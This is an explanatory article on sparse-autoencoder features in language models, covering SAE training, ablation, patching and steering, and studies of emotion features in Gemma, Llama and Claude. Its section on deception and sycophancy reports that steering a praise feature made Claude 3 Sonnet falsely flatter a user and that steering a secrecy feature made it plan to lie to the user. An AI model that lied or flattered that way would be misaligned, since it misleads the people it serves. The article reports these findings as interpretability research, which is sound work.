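# Sparse-autoencoder features for emotion, safety behaviour, language and reasoning in language models

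## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it gets tied to a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, is a direction paired with a number for how strongly that direction is present at a given point in the text. Raw activations mean little to a human reader, but many features respond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in a program or a flattering remark. Since 2024 researchers have also named features for sadness, refusal, deception and step-by-step reasoning, though how reliable such a name is depends on how it was assigned.

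### Activations and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the list into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The usual input to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the residual stream at one token and one layer, which is a vector of about 4,000 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta.

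Studying a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a direction in the space of activations for each concept, with slight overlap between directions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token.

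If that is right, researchers should look for a large set of directions of which only a few are in use at a time, which is what an SAE learns. Superposition is still a hypothesis, though. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that applied SAEs to a commercial model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call it a useful theory but admit that it has not had much testing.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

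An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f(x)$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Some papers call the features "latents" to distinguish them from whatever concepts the language model itself represents.

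Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find. Training adjusts the matrices over billions of tokens of text, while the language model stays frozen, to make one quantity small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of feature activation and so pushes most features to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. (Templeton and colleagues also multiply each $f_i$ by the length of $d_i$. Otherwise training could dodge the penalty with tiny activations and very long directions.)

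With an L1 penalty, $\sigma$ is normally a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so active features come out too weak, a flaw called shrinkage. Two later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations at each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, passes values above it unchanged, and replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which counts the active features regardless of their size. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer JumpReLU because it performed slightly better and because the number of active features can vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes that number at $K$.

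The reconstruction is never perfect. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is an error term that no feature describes. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active over ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working features.

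### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show what the penalty does. Let the activation be $x = (3, 1)$, set the decoder bias to zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and the diagonal $(0.707, 0.707)$. Three directions in a plane are superposition in miniature. The code $(3, 1, 0)$ uses the two axes and rebuilds $x$ exactly. So does the code $(2, 0, 1.41)$, which uses the first axis and the diagonal:

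$$2 \cdot (1, 0) + 1.41 \cdot (0.707, 0.707) = (3, 1)$$

Both codes have the same reconstruction error, but the L1 penalty favours the diagonal code, whose entries sum to $2 + 1.41 = 3.41$, over the axes code, whose entries sum to $3 + 1 = 4$. An L0 penalty or TopK with $K = 2$ would not favour either, since each code has two non-zero entries. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage: with $\lambda = 0.2$, the code with the lowest total loss is roughly $(1.94, 0, 1.36)$, and its reconstruction falls slightly short of $x$.

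Now remove the diagonal feature from the code $(2, 0, 1.41)$. Feature ablation sets its activation to zero, which leaves $(2, 0)$. Directional ablation removes everything in $x$ that lies along the diagonal, whichever feature put it there:

$$x - (x \cdot d)\,d = (3, 1) - 2.83 \cdot (0.707, 0.707) = (1, -1)$$

The results differ because the first axis has a component along the diagonal. Its activation of 2 contributes another 1.41 in that direction, which feature ablation leaves in place. If training had instead settled on the code $(3, 1, 0)$, zeroing the diagonal feature would have changed nothing, while directional ablation would still have given $(1, -1)$. The effect of ablating a feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary, so a paper that reports having "removed" a concept has to specify which operation it used.

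### From feature to concept

The choice of model, layer and SAE limits which emotion or refusal features a study can find. Templeton and colleagues picked the middle layer because they expected abstract concepts there. For some prompts they found mostly features of the input or the output, and suspected that the interesting computation happened in earlier or later layers. Dictionary size also matters. One San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE corresponds to two in the mid-sized one and eleven in the largest. Sonnet could list every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the largest SAE, which has 34 million features. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

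With millions of candidate features, researchers usually search for those tied to a concept by contrastive selection. They run the model on texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, then keep the features that are more active on the first set. Templeton and colleagues used small groups of positive and negative prompts, since the features that fire hardest on a single prompt often track punctuation or particular words. For pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, they excluded features that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift.

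Selecting features this way shows only that they correlate with whatever separates the two sets of texts. If the sad examples are all diary entries and the neutral ones are all news reports, a diary feature will look like a sadness feature. Strong activity is also a poor guide to a feature's importance. When Templeton and colleagues had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most to the answer. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, which did matter, ranked 70th by activity.

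The same two sets of texts can also give a direction without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation on one set from the average on the other. This difference-of-means vector is the natural alternative to an SAE feature. Templeton and colleagues built such vectors from a handful of their own prompts. They could not interpret any of the vectors from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases could not use the vectors to steer the model. They claimed this only for very small samples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that simple baselines have since beaten SAEs in two large evaluations.

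Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, name 36,864 features of a small model in the usual way. They collect the 16 passages that activate each feature most, show them to another language model, and ask for a short description. Some descriptions name a clear concept, such as keyboard shortcuts. But one covers file extensions, the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", which happened to appear together but have no obvious shared concept.

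Peng and colleagues describe scoring a label by having a language model mark which texts in a set contain the labelled concept, then measuring how well those marks agree with the feature's actual activations. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activating texts for each of four hand-picked features. The strongest activations fitted the labels well, and the weaker ones fitted less well. They found it harder to check whether a feature fires every time its concept appears. A good score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the usual measures fail to distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

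These labels describe what activates a feature. Shu and colleagues also cover a second family of methods, which label a feature by its effect on the output, using the words whose logits its decoder direction raises. The two labels can differ, and Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond reliably to something yet have no function in the model. A label is best treated as a hypothesis that can be tested on new texts and by intervening on the feature.

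### Ablation, patching and steering

There are three main ways to intervene on a feature. The first, ablation, sets the feature to zero to test whether the model needs it. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the words *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and measured how much each feature favoured "sad" over "happy" as the next word. Two features had the largest effect when set to zero. One is active when somebody wants to be alone. The other is active on expressions of sadness, and it was already active on "John feels", before the model had produced any word for the emotion. This is evidence that the model needed these features to favour "sad" over "happy" on that prompt. Finding no effect would have been weaker evidence, because other features can carry the same information.

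Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to find out what information they carry. Suppose the prompt in the second run has John asking for a party. If copying the activations at "feels" from the first run into the second makes "sad" more likely, those activations carry enough information to shift the answer. A researcher can copy a whole layer or a single feature's contribution, and a narrower copy supports a more specific conclusion. One advantage of patching is that the model actually produced the copied values.

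Steering does not have that advantage. It adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs,

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i,$$

or it clamps the feature to a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues clamped: they replaced the feature's activation at every token and left the SAE's error term untouched. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. A result like that shows sufficiency, in the sense that pushing the direction is enough to bring the behaviour about. It does not show that the model gets there by the same route when nobody is pushing, and the pushes are large. Interesting effects typically needed values outside anything the feature reached on ordinary text, while values around a hundred times the maximum reduced the output to nonsense such as one token repeated without end.

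Steering and ablation work best together. Steering alone may show only what an abnormal activation can do, and ablation alone may show only that damaging the model breaks it. Random features of similar strength are a useful control for both.

### Deception and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet

Claims about deception and sycophancy features go back to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024. The paper describes a sycophantic praise feature that activates on excessive flattery. With this feature set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet congratulated a user on inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses", whereas the unsteered model had politely explained that the phrase was old. Setting a secrecy feature to five times its maximum led the model to write a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

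Another experiment instead made Sonnet more truthful. When asked to forget a word, Sonnet would normally claim that it had, though it cannot do this. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping that feature to twice its maximum activation made the model give the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. These results are striking, but each comes from one or a few prompts, with no count of how often the effect appears.

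The labels also need careful interpretation. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI system that has behaved well becomes powerful enough to stop doing so. The texts that most activate the feature of that name include a company buyer's bait-and-switch and online platforms that introduce advertising once they dominate their market. The feature seems to represent going back on one's word in general, which is unsurprising in a model trained on human text. Templeton and colleagues say much the same about the whole group of features, since the model was trained on many stories of betrayal. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and add that they have not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

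### The public collections

Claude 3 Sonnet was a closed model, so outsiders could not repeat any of this on it. Training SAEs from scratch also takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. Most later studies therefore use the same few ready-made collections.

| Collection | Language models | Where the SAEs sit | Sparsity rule |
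|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream at every layer of 2B and 9B; three residual-stream layers of 27B | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 | Attention, MLP and residual stream, every layer | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention, MLP and residual stream, every layer | TopK |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream, every layer | TopK |
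| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Attention, MLP and residual stream at every layer of 1.7B and 4B; residual stream at layers 0–8 of 8B | JumpReLU |

Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, with dictionaries from about 16,000 to about a million features. Google DeepMind (2025) announced its successor in December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the new set includes transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of a block of the model from its input. Llama Scope comes in two sizes, 32,000 and 128,000 features. The Chinese company Alibaba made both the Qwen models and the last collection in the table. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes that collection and compares all five. When the paper appeared in June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues had promised the weights but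 not yet released them.

Of the two Qwen collections, Qwen-Scope covers base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, while the one from He and colleagues covers instruction-tuned models, which have had that further training. Gemma Scope also covers mostly base models, with SAEs for the instruction-tuned 9B model at only three layers. Refusals and an assistant's manner come largely from the further training, so a researcher who looks for them in a chat model with a base-model SAE is assuming that the dictionary carries over, which needs to be checked separately.

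## Features that drive the recognition of six emotions

Emotion recognition suits this kind of study because the model can answer in a single word, so researchers can track that word's logit. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) looks for the features that make a model answer "fear" or "disgust" after reading about somebody's experience. (Lead author Bangzhao Shu is not the Shu who wrote the 2025 survey on SAEs.) The paper dates from April 2026 and its current version from October. It covers seven models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B.

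Shu and colleagues use 9,870 short texts in which people describe something that happened to them and report the emotion they felt. The six possible labels are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. In one text, an aeroplane hits heavy turbulence and suddenly drops. The prompt gives the story and ends with "the emotion implied is:", so the next token should be the label. The researchers read the features at the last token of the prompt. This is a sensible place to look because information about the story must reach that position before it can affect the answer. However, the model is also about to output one particular word there, which is the basis of the main objection to the study.

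### Choosing the features

The first of the four selection steps discards features that are seldom active at the last token. The second sets each remaining feature to zero and measures how far the emotion's logit falls. This tests whether the answer depends on the feature, which contrastive selection does not test.

A feature can pass the second step for several emotions at once, so the third step measures selectivity. If $p_e$ is the share of the feature's total effect that falls on emotion $e$, the normalised entropy is

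$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{e=1}^{6} p_e \ln p_e$$

$H$ is 0 when the whole effect falls on one emotion and 1 when all six get equal shares. For a hypothetical feature with 80% of its effect on fear, 10% on surprise and 10% on sadness, the sum is 0.64. Dividing by $\ln 6 = 1.79$ gives $H = 0.36$, so the feature is fairly selective. Another hypothetical feature, with 30% each on anger and disgust and 20% each on fear and sadness, has $H = 0.76$ and looks more like a feature for bad experiences in general.

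The fourth step trims the list for each emotion to the smallest set of features that still produces the effect. This leaves an average of about 251 features per model-SAE pairing. The number depends heavily on the model and the SAE, ranging from 121 to 518 across the 11 pairings.

An earlier version of the paper, which covered three of the seven models, traced how Gemma 2 2B processes the aeroplane story. The first features that matter respond to punctuation and other surface details. At layer 16 (of 26, counting from zero), a feature for stunts and action sequences feeds one for evacuations and emergencies at layer 17, which feeds the first fear feature at layer 18. More fear features follow, and the one with the largest effect on the answer is in the last layer. The path makes sense, but it comes from one story, and the features were labelled automatically. Some labels listed in the earlier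 version make less sense. For example, one anger feature is described as "punctuation and formatting in the text".

### Ablation, patching and restoration

Zeroing the selected features in an early layer turns fewer than 20% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with around 80% in late layers. Part of this effect follows from the selection method, which chose features that lowered the label's logit when ablated. Part of it could also be general damage from removing dozens of active features at once.

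Ablating random features would show how many of the flips come from general damage, but the October version reports no such control in its main text or appendix. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran a good control of this kind on Gemma 2 2B. They too ablated at the last token of the prompt, on tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the text. They then repeated each ablation 20 times with other sets of features, matched in number and similar in how often and how strongly they are active. On one task, zeroing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. Across twelve combinations of task and SAE, average accuracy with the matched sets never fell below 92%. If emotion prompts behave similarly, random damage explains little of an 80% flip rate, though it could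 explain many of the flips in early layers.

The choice of SAE also matters. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that each respond to a single token. With Llama Scope, the token's rank returned to within twice its original value 96–98% of the time, because other features compensated for the deleted one. Gemma Scope features were harder to replace. A low flip rate in Llama may therefore be due more to the SAE than to the model.

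Patching tests whether the features are enough to produce an answer. Shu and colleagues copied the activations of a target emotion's features into a run on a text with a different emotion, and counted how often the answer changed to the target. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had earlier run a coarser version of this test in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), patching whole activations at the last token. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, their patches had no effect in the early layers and transferred the emotion reliably from about layer 10.

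The most elaborate test checks whether the features in one layer act through those in the next. Shu and colleagues zero an emotion's features in one layer and record how far the label's logit falls. They then zero them again, but this time set the emotion's features in the next layer back to their original values and see how much of the logit returns. These are the averages over the seven models:

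| Emotion | Logit lost after zeroing one layer's features | Logit regained after restoring the next layer's | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1.45 | 1.26 | 0.91 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| Joy | 1.29 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| Sadness | 1.09 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Anger | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Disgust | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

(The last column averages the shares themselves, so it is not exactly the third column divided by the second.)

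So nearly all of the effect for fear passes through the next layer's fear features, while about a third of the effect for disgust takes some other route. We would expect high recovery if each layer worked out a little more about the emotion than the one before, but also if layer 19 computed nothing new about fear. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a direction written at layer 18 is still present at layer 19, where a second SAE will probably have a feature for much the same direction. Zeroing the first feature weakens the second, and restoring the second puts the direction back.

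### Why disgust and surprise go wrong

The models recognize some of the six emotions much better than others. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that fit it) and recall (the share of texts fitting the label that received it). A perfect score is 1. Without any help, Gemma 2 2B scores 0.72 on fear and 0.79 on joy but only 0.28 on both disgust and surprise.

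For disgust, Shu and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Disgust features are weaker than those for other emotions and tend to activate alongside them, and anger features often dominate. The disgust and anger sets share few features, with a Jaccard index (the number of shared features divided by the number in either set) of 0.12. But their average activation strengths have a correlation of 0.48. So the problem is mostly that separate features activate together and the anger features are stronger.

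The earlier version found no feature specifically for disgust, only features for related concepts such as negative sentiment and emotional turmoil. Shu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model builds disgust from such concepts, but they also say that wider SAEs might give finer detail. As with the London boroughs missing from the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the lack of a disgust feature does not establish that Gemma lacks the concept. The October version sorts Gemma 2 2B's disgust features into two clusters, one for physical contamination and one for offensive behaviour. The top texts for the first cluster include descriptions of a spoiled pistachio and somebody eating live worms, while those for the second include descriptions of a cruel soldier and a drunk who insults a stranger. The boundary is loose, since two texts about people spitting are in the second cluster.

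Surprise fits the theory less well. Shu and colleagues call its features highly concentrated, like those of fear, and the average effect per feature is slightly larger for surprise (1.10) than for fear (1.04). Yet the models recognise fear well and surprise badly, so concentration cannot determine how well a model recognises an emotion. Correct answers for surprise are also hard to overturn by ablation, even though its recognition supposedly depends on a few strong features.

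The restoration test helps explain this last puzzle. Zeroing surprise features lowers the label's logit by 1.38 on average, almost as much as the drop for fear. But the answer changes only if another label overtakes it, which depends on the label's original lead. If the few surprise texts that a model gets right are obvious ones with a large lead, their answers will survive a drop that would change an answer with a smaller lead. Features outside the selected set, or the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may also support the label. The effect of the selected features can therefore be concentrated in a few strong ones that still carry only part of the evidence.

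Each label records the emotion the writer felt, which a reader may not be able to infer from the text. For crowd-enVENT, one of the source collections, people described an event that had made them feel a given emotion. Tak and colleagues report that other people who read these descriptions chose the right label from 13 options only about half the time, where chance is about 7%. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labelled pride, but joy would have been a reasonable guess. Tak and colleagues therefore analysed only texts for which the model's label matched the writer's.

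Ambiguous labels affect surprise most, because surprise often comes with another emotion. The falling aeroplane could be labelled surprise as easily as fear, and unexpected good news is both surprising and joyful. A simple classifier that Shu and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B's feature activations could distinguish disgust from anger only after layer 17 and still confused surprise with joy in the last layer. They acknowledge that the labels are ambiguous, which may limit the surprise score regardless of the intervention.

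The surprise texts also come from fewer sources. Surprise is not among the seven emotions that *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019) lists for the older collection ISEAR, or the seven labels that *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) gives for its follow-up, enISEAR. That leaves crowd-enVENT and EXPRESS. EXPRESS, which Shu, ElSherief and others introduced in *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), is a set of Reddit posts with the author's own emotion word masked. A feature that tracks the style of Reddit posts could therefore look a little like a surprise feature, for the same reason that a diary feature can look like a sadness feature.

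### Scaling the features

If weak features explain the errors, strengthening them should help. Shu and colleagues learn a multiplier $s_i$ for each selected feature, so that an activation $f_i$ becomes $s_i f_i$. Training the multipliers minimises

$$L = L_{CE} + \alpha\, D_{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_s) + \lambda \sum_i |s_i - 1|$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, penalizes wrong labels. The second penalizes differences between the steered model's token probabilities $p_s$ and the original probabilities $p_o$, so that the model can still write normally. The third keeps most multipliers at 1. The language model's weights do not change during training.

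The table gives averages over the seven models. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the emotions' F1 scores. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contains worked examples. EmoEvent and XED are outside datasets that were not used to train the multipliers.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Disgust | Surprise | EmoEvent | XED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Few-shot prompting | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
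| Scaled features | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The gains are largest where the theory predicts, and they carry over to the outside datasets, unlike the gains from few-shot prompting. All seven models improved on the main dataset, but four are versions of Gemma 3, so these are not seven independent trials. Scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

Shu and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from give-away words in the stories. They removed every test text that contained a word or word pair strongly associated with one label and reused the same multipliers on the remaining 1,332 texts. Average macro-F1 still rose from 0.54 to 0.65. Rewording the question in the prompt reduced the gain more. With three other wordings, the average rose from 0.60 to 0.65, about half the original gain, and the score of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B fell from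 0.64 to 0.61.

It is less clear whether any of this needs an SAE. Shu and colleagues compared their method with steering by plain emotion vectors, which are directions computed without an SAE. On EmoEvent, the plain vectors beat the scaled features in five of the seven models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied similar vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

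The earlier version of the paper had two further baselines. The first scaled the same number of randomly chosen features and scored exactly the same as the unaided model. This is a very weak control, because most features in a dictionary are zero at any given token, and multiplying zero changes nothing. The second baseline, which was much stronger, scaled the 5% of features that were most active in each layer, without testing their effect on the answer. It scored 0.62 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.66 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.66, 0.71 and 0.70 for the causally selected features. In Llama, then, choosing features by their effect was almost no better than choosing them by their activity.

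In Gemma 2 2B, training on five labelled texts per emotion was enough for a macro-F1 of 0.64, and more texts did not help. Only 26 multipliers moved by more than 10%. A surprise feature in the last layer rose to 1.41 and a feature for expressions of anger fell to 0.81, which is consistent with training strengthening weak emotions and damping dominant ones. A feature for special characters and formatting also fell, to 0.67, for no clear reason. The training may repair the model's understanding of disgust and surprise, or it may correct how readily the model uses each label. An obvious baseline for testing this is six learned constants, one added to each label's logit.

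### Emotion or answer word

A broader problem is that a "fear" feature at the end of the prompt might represent either the fear of the person in the story or just the prediction that the next word should be "fear". A feature of the second kind would easily pass all four selection steps. It is active whenever the model is about to answer "fear", removing it lowers that logit, it has little effect on the other labels, and a handful of such features would be sufficient. Ablating them would flip answers, patching them would carry the answer into another run, and scaling them would change how often the model uses the label, so the main results would look much the same either way.

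There are good reasons to think that late features are often of this kind. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, the tokens that activated a feature tended to match the tokens that its decoder direction promotes. In the last third, there was almost no match, and amplifying a feature now raised the probability of the tokens it promotes. Similarly, Cho and colleagues found that deleting one of their single-token features disrupts the following layers if the feature is in an early layer, but changes the output directly if it is in a late one. And if Tak and colleagues are right that the emotion is largely determined by the middle layers, the late layers may do little more than convert it into words.

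The study's strongest results come from those late layers, where ablation flips most answers. In the earlier version, scaling only the late features of Gemma 2 2B raised macro-F1 from 0.55 to 0.63, as much as scaling features from all layers. Scaling only early features raised it to 0.56, and only middle features to 0.57. Removing texts with give-away words does not address this objection, which concerns the word in the answer rather than words in the story.

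A quick first check on a feature is to list the words whose logits its decoder direction raises most. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, ran this check on 131,072 features in seconds on an ordinary processor. They were looking for features that push the model to write the word for an emotion, which they call naming-gates. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found single features that did this for 24 of 27 emotions. These were at layer 15 of 32, so answer-word features can occur well before the end of a model. The check can miss some naming-gates because they promote words that only suggest a mood, even though steering with them still makes the model name the emotion. If "fear" tops a feature's list, that is strong evidence against reading it as a feature for the emotion itself, but if the word is absent, the feature could still be either kind.

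The models do seem to use the content of the story to reach the answer. The best evidence is that features for stunts and emergencies come before any feature for fear on the path through the aeroplane story, and that the disgust features are split between contaminated food and bad behaviour. If these features only produced the word "disgust", there would be no reason for them to differ by kind of disgust. It remains unclear whether the late features, which drive the main results, still represent that content.

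Changing the answer format would test this directly. If the prompt lists the emotions as options A to F and asks for a letter, a feature that represents the character's fear should still affect the answer, acting on whichever letter stands for fear even after the options are shuffled. A feature that only promotes the word "fear" should lose most of its influence.

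## Emotion features compared with human ratings and with plain emotion vectors

If a fear feature represents more than the word "fear", it should be close to features for panic and far from features for contentment. Psychologists often describe these relations with two numbers, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how worked up a person is while feeling it). Rage and boredom are both unpleasant, but rage is higher in arousal. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether SAE features follow the same two dimensions.

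### Emotion spaces built from word lists

Wu and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with public SAEs. They studied only English and Chinese, despite the paper's title. For each of 26 emotions, including nostalgia and awkwardness, they took the words that people in a large survey associated with the emotion's name, about 290 in English and 241 in Chinese. They ran each word through the model and kept the ten whose feature activations were most similar to those of the emotion's name. Every feature active on any of these ten words went into that emotion's set, and the 26 sets formed the "emotion space" for the language.

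This definition is broad enough to include about half the dictionary in each language. At layer 9 of Gemma, with a dictionary of 16,384 features, the English space has 8,249 features and the Chinese space has 7,947. They share 5,662, compared with about 4,000 for two random sets of those sizes. Fear alone has 986 features in English. Many of these probably respond to a word's spelling or grammar, and the method has no step to exclude them.

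For the first comparison with human ratings, Wu and colleagues trained a neural network to compress the feature activations of 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words into three dimensions. Human ratings were available for 7,178 of the English words and 3,319 of the Chinese words. All three dimensions correlated with both valence and arousal at p < 0.001, but with this many words, even a correlation below 0.1 could reach that threshold. The network was also trained with the emotion labels to place words with the same label close together. Because joy words are more pleasant than fear words, grouping words by label will produce a valence gradient almost regardless of what the features represent.

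The other comparison, which is better, used a regression model to predict the ratings of single words directly from their features. It covered 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words and was tested on held-out words. The features shared by the English and Chinese spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, while features outside both spaces did much worse. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, and a model trained on one language worked less well on the other. But the outside features, by definition, do not activate on around 500 emotion words, and many of them may not activate on most single words. A fairer control would be a space of the same size built from lists of foods or tools.

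Even a perfect correlation would not show that the model has learned anything about emotion beyond how people write. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, provides the most useful baseline. Before its first layer runs, a model looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Hollowell averaged Gemma 2 27B's embeddings over stories about 171 emotions, ignoring word order and context. The main axis of variation between emotions correlated at 0.48 with human valence ratings, rising to 0.72 by layer 31 of 46. For arousal, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67.

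So a good part of the agreement on valence comes from vocabulary alone. Agreement on arousal depends on the model's layers, which were also trained on human text. Agreement with human ratings is a reasonable check that features track emotional meaning, but it is poor evidence that a model "shares emotion with humans".

Wu and colleagues also steered the models. For each emotion, they selected about 40 features in Gemma and four in Llama, summed their decoder directions, and added a multiple of the sum at every token of the prompt. The models then wrote sentences based on 400 neutral words, and a separate classifier scored the emotion. The score for the intended emotion rose steadily with steering strength in both models. The significance test shuffled the steering strengths, so it shows that strength matters but doesn't show that these features work better than others.

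Wu and colleagues' examples from open-ended questions are mixed. When steered towards anger and asked about a moving painting, Gemma called it an insult. But when steered towards confusion, it had a Nobel laureate describe loneliness, and when steered towards amusement, it had a disappointed customer only hope for a restock. They acknowledge that they could not reliably produce all 26 emotions.

### Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors

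The best-known study of emotion in a language model does not use SAE features for its main results, although some reports say that it does. Sofroniew and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The list of author contributions mentions an early look at emotion-related dictionary features, which may have caused the confusion.)

They had Sonnet write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, 205,200 stories in all. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\mu_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, its vector is

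$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_k \mu_k$$

These vectors also captured things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues collected activations on deliberately unemotional dialogues and found the directions along which those activations varied most, enough to cover half the variance. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector, which is directional ablation applied to a vector instead of an activation. This made the readings less noisy, but the main findings also held without it.

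One test checks whether a "terrified" vector simply responds to frightening words. A cheerful user reports taking Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The activations show no systematic difference in early layers, but in late layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, especially at the colon just before the assistant's reply. The user expresses no fear in either version, so the model must have combined the dose with learned information about the drug. The word ratings used by Wu and colleagues cannot test for this because each word appears without context.

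In the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and asked Sonnet to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activation along the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with that activity's score, and the correlation for "hostile" was −0.74.

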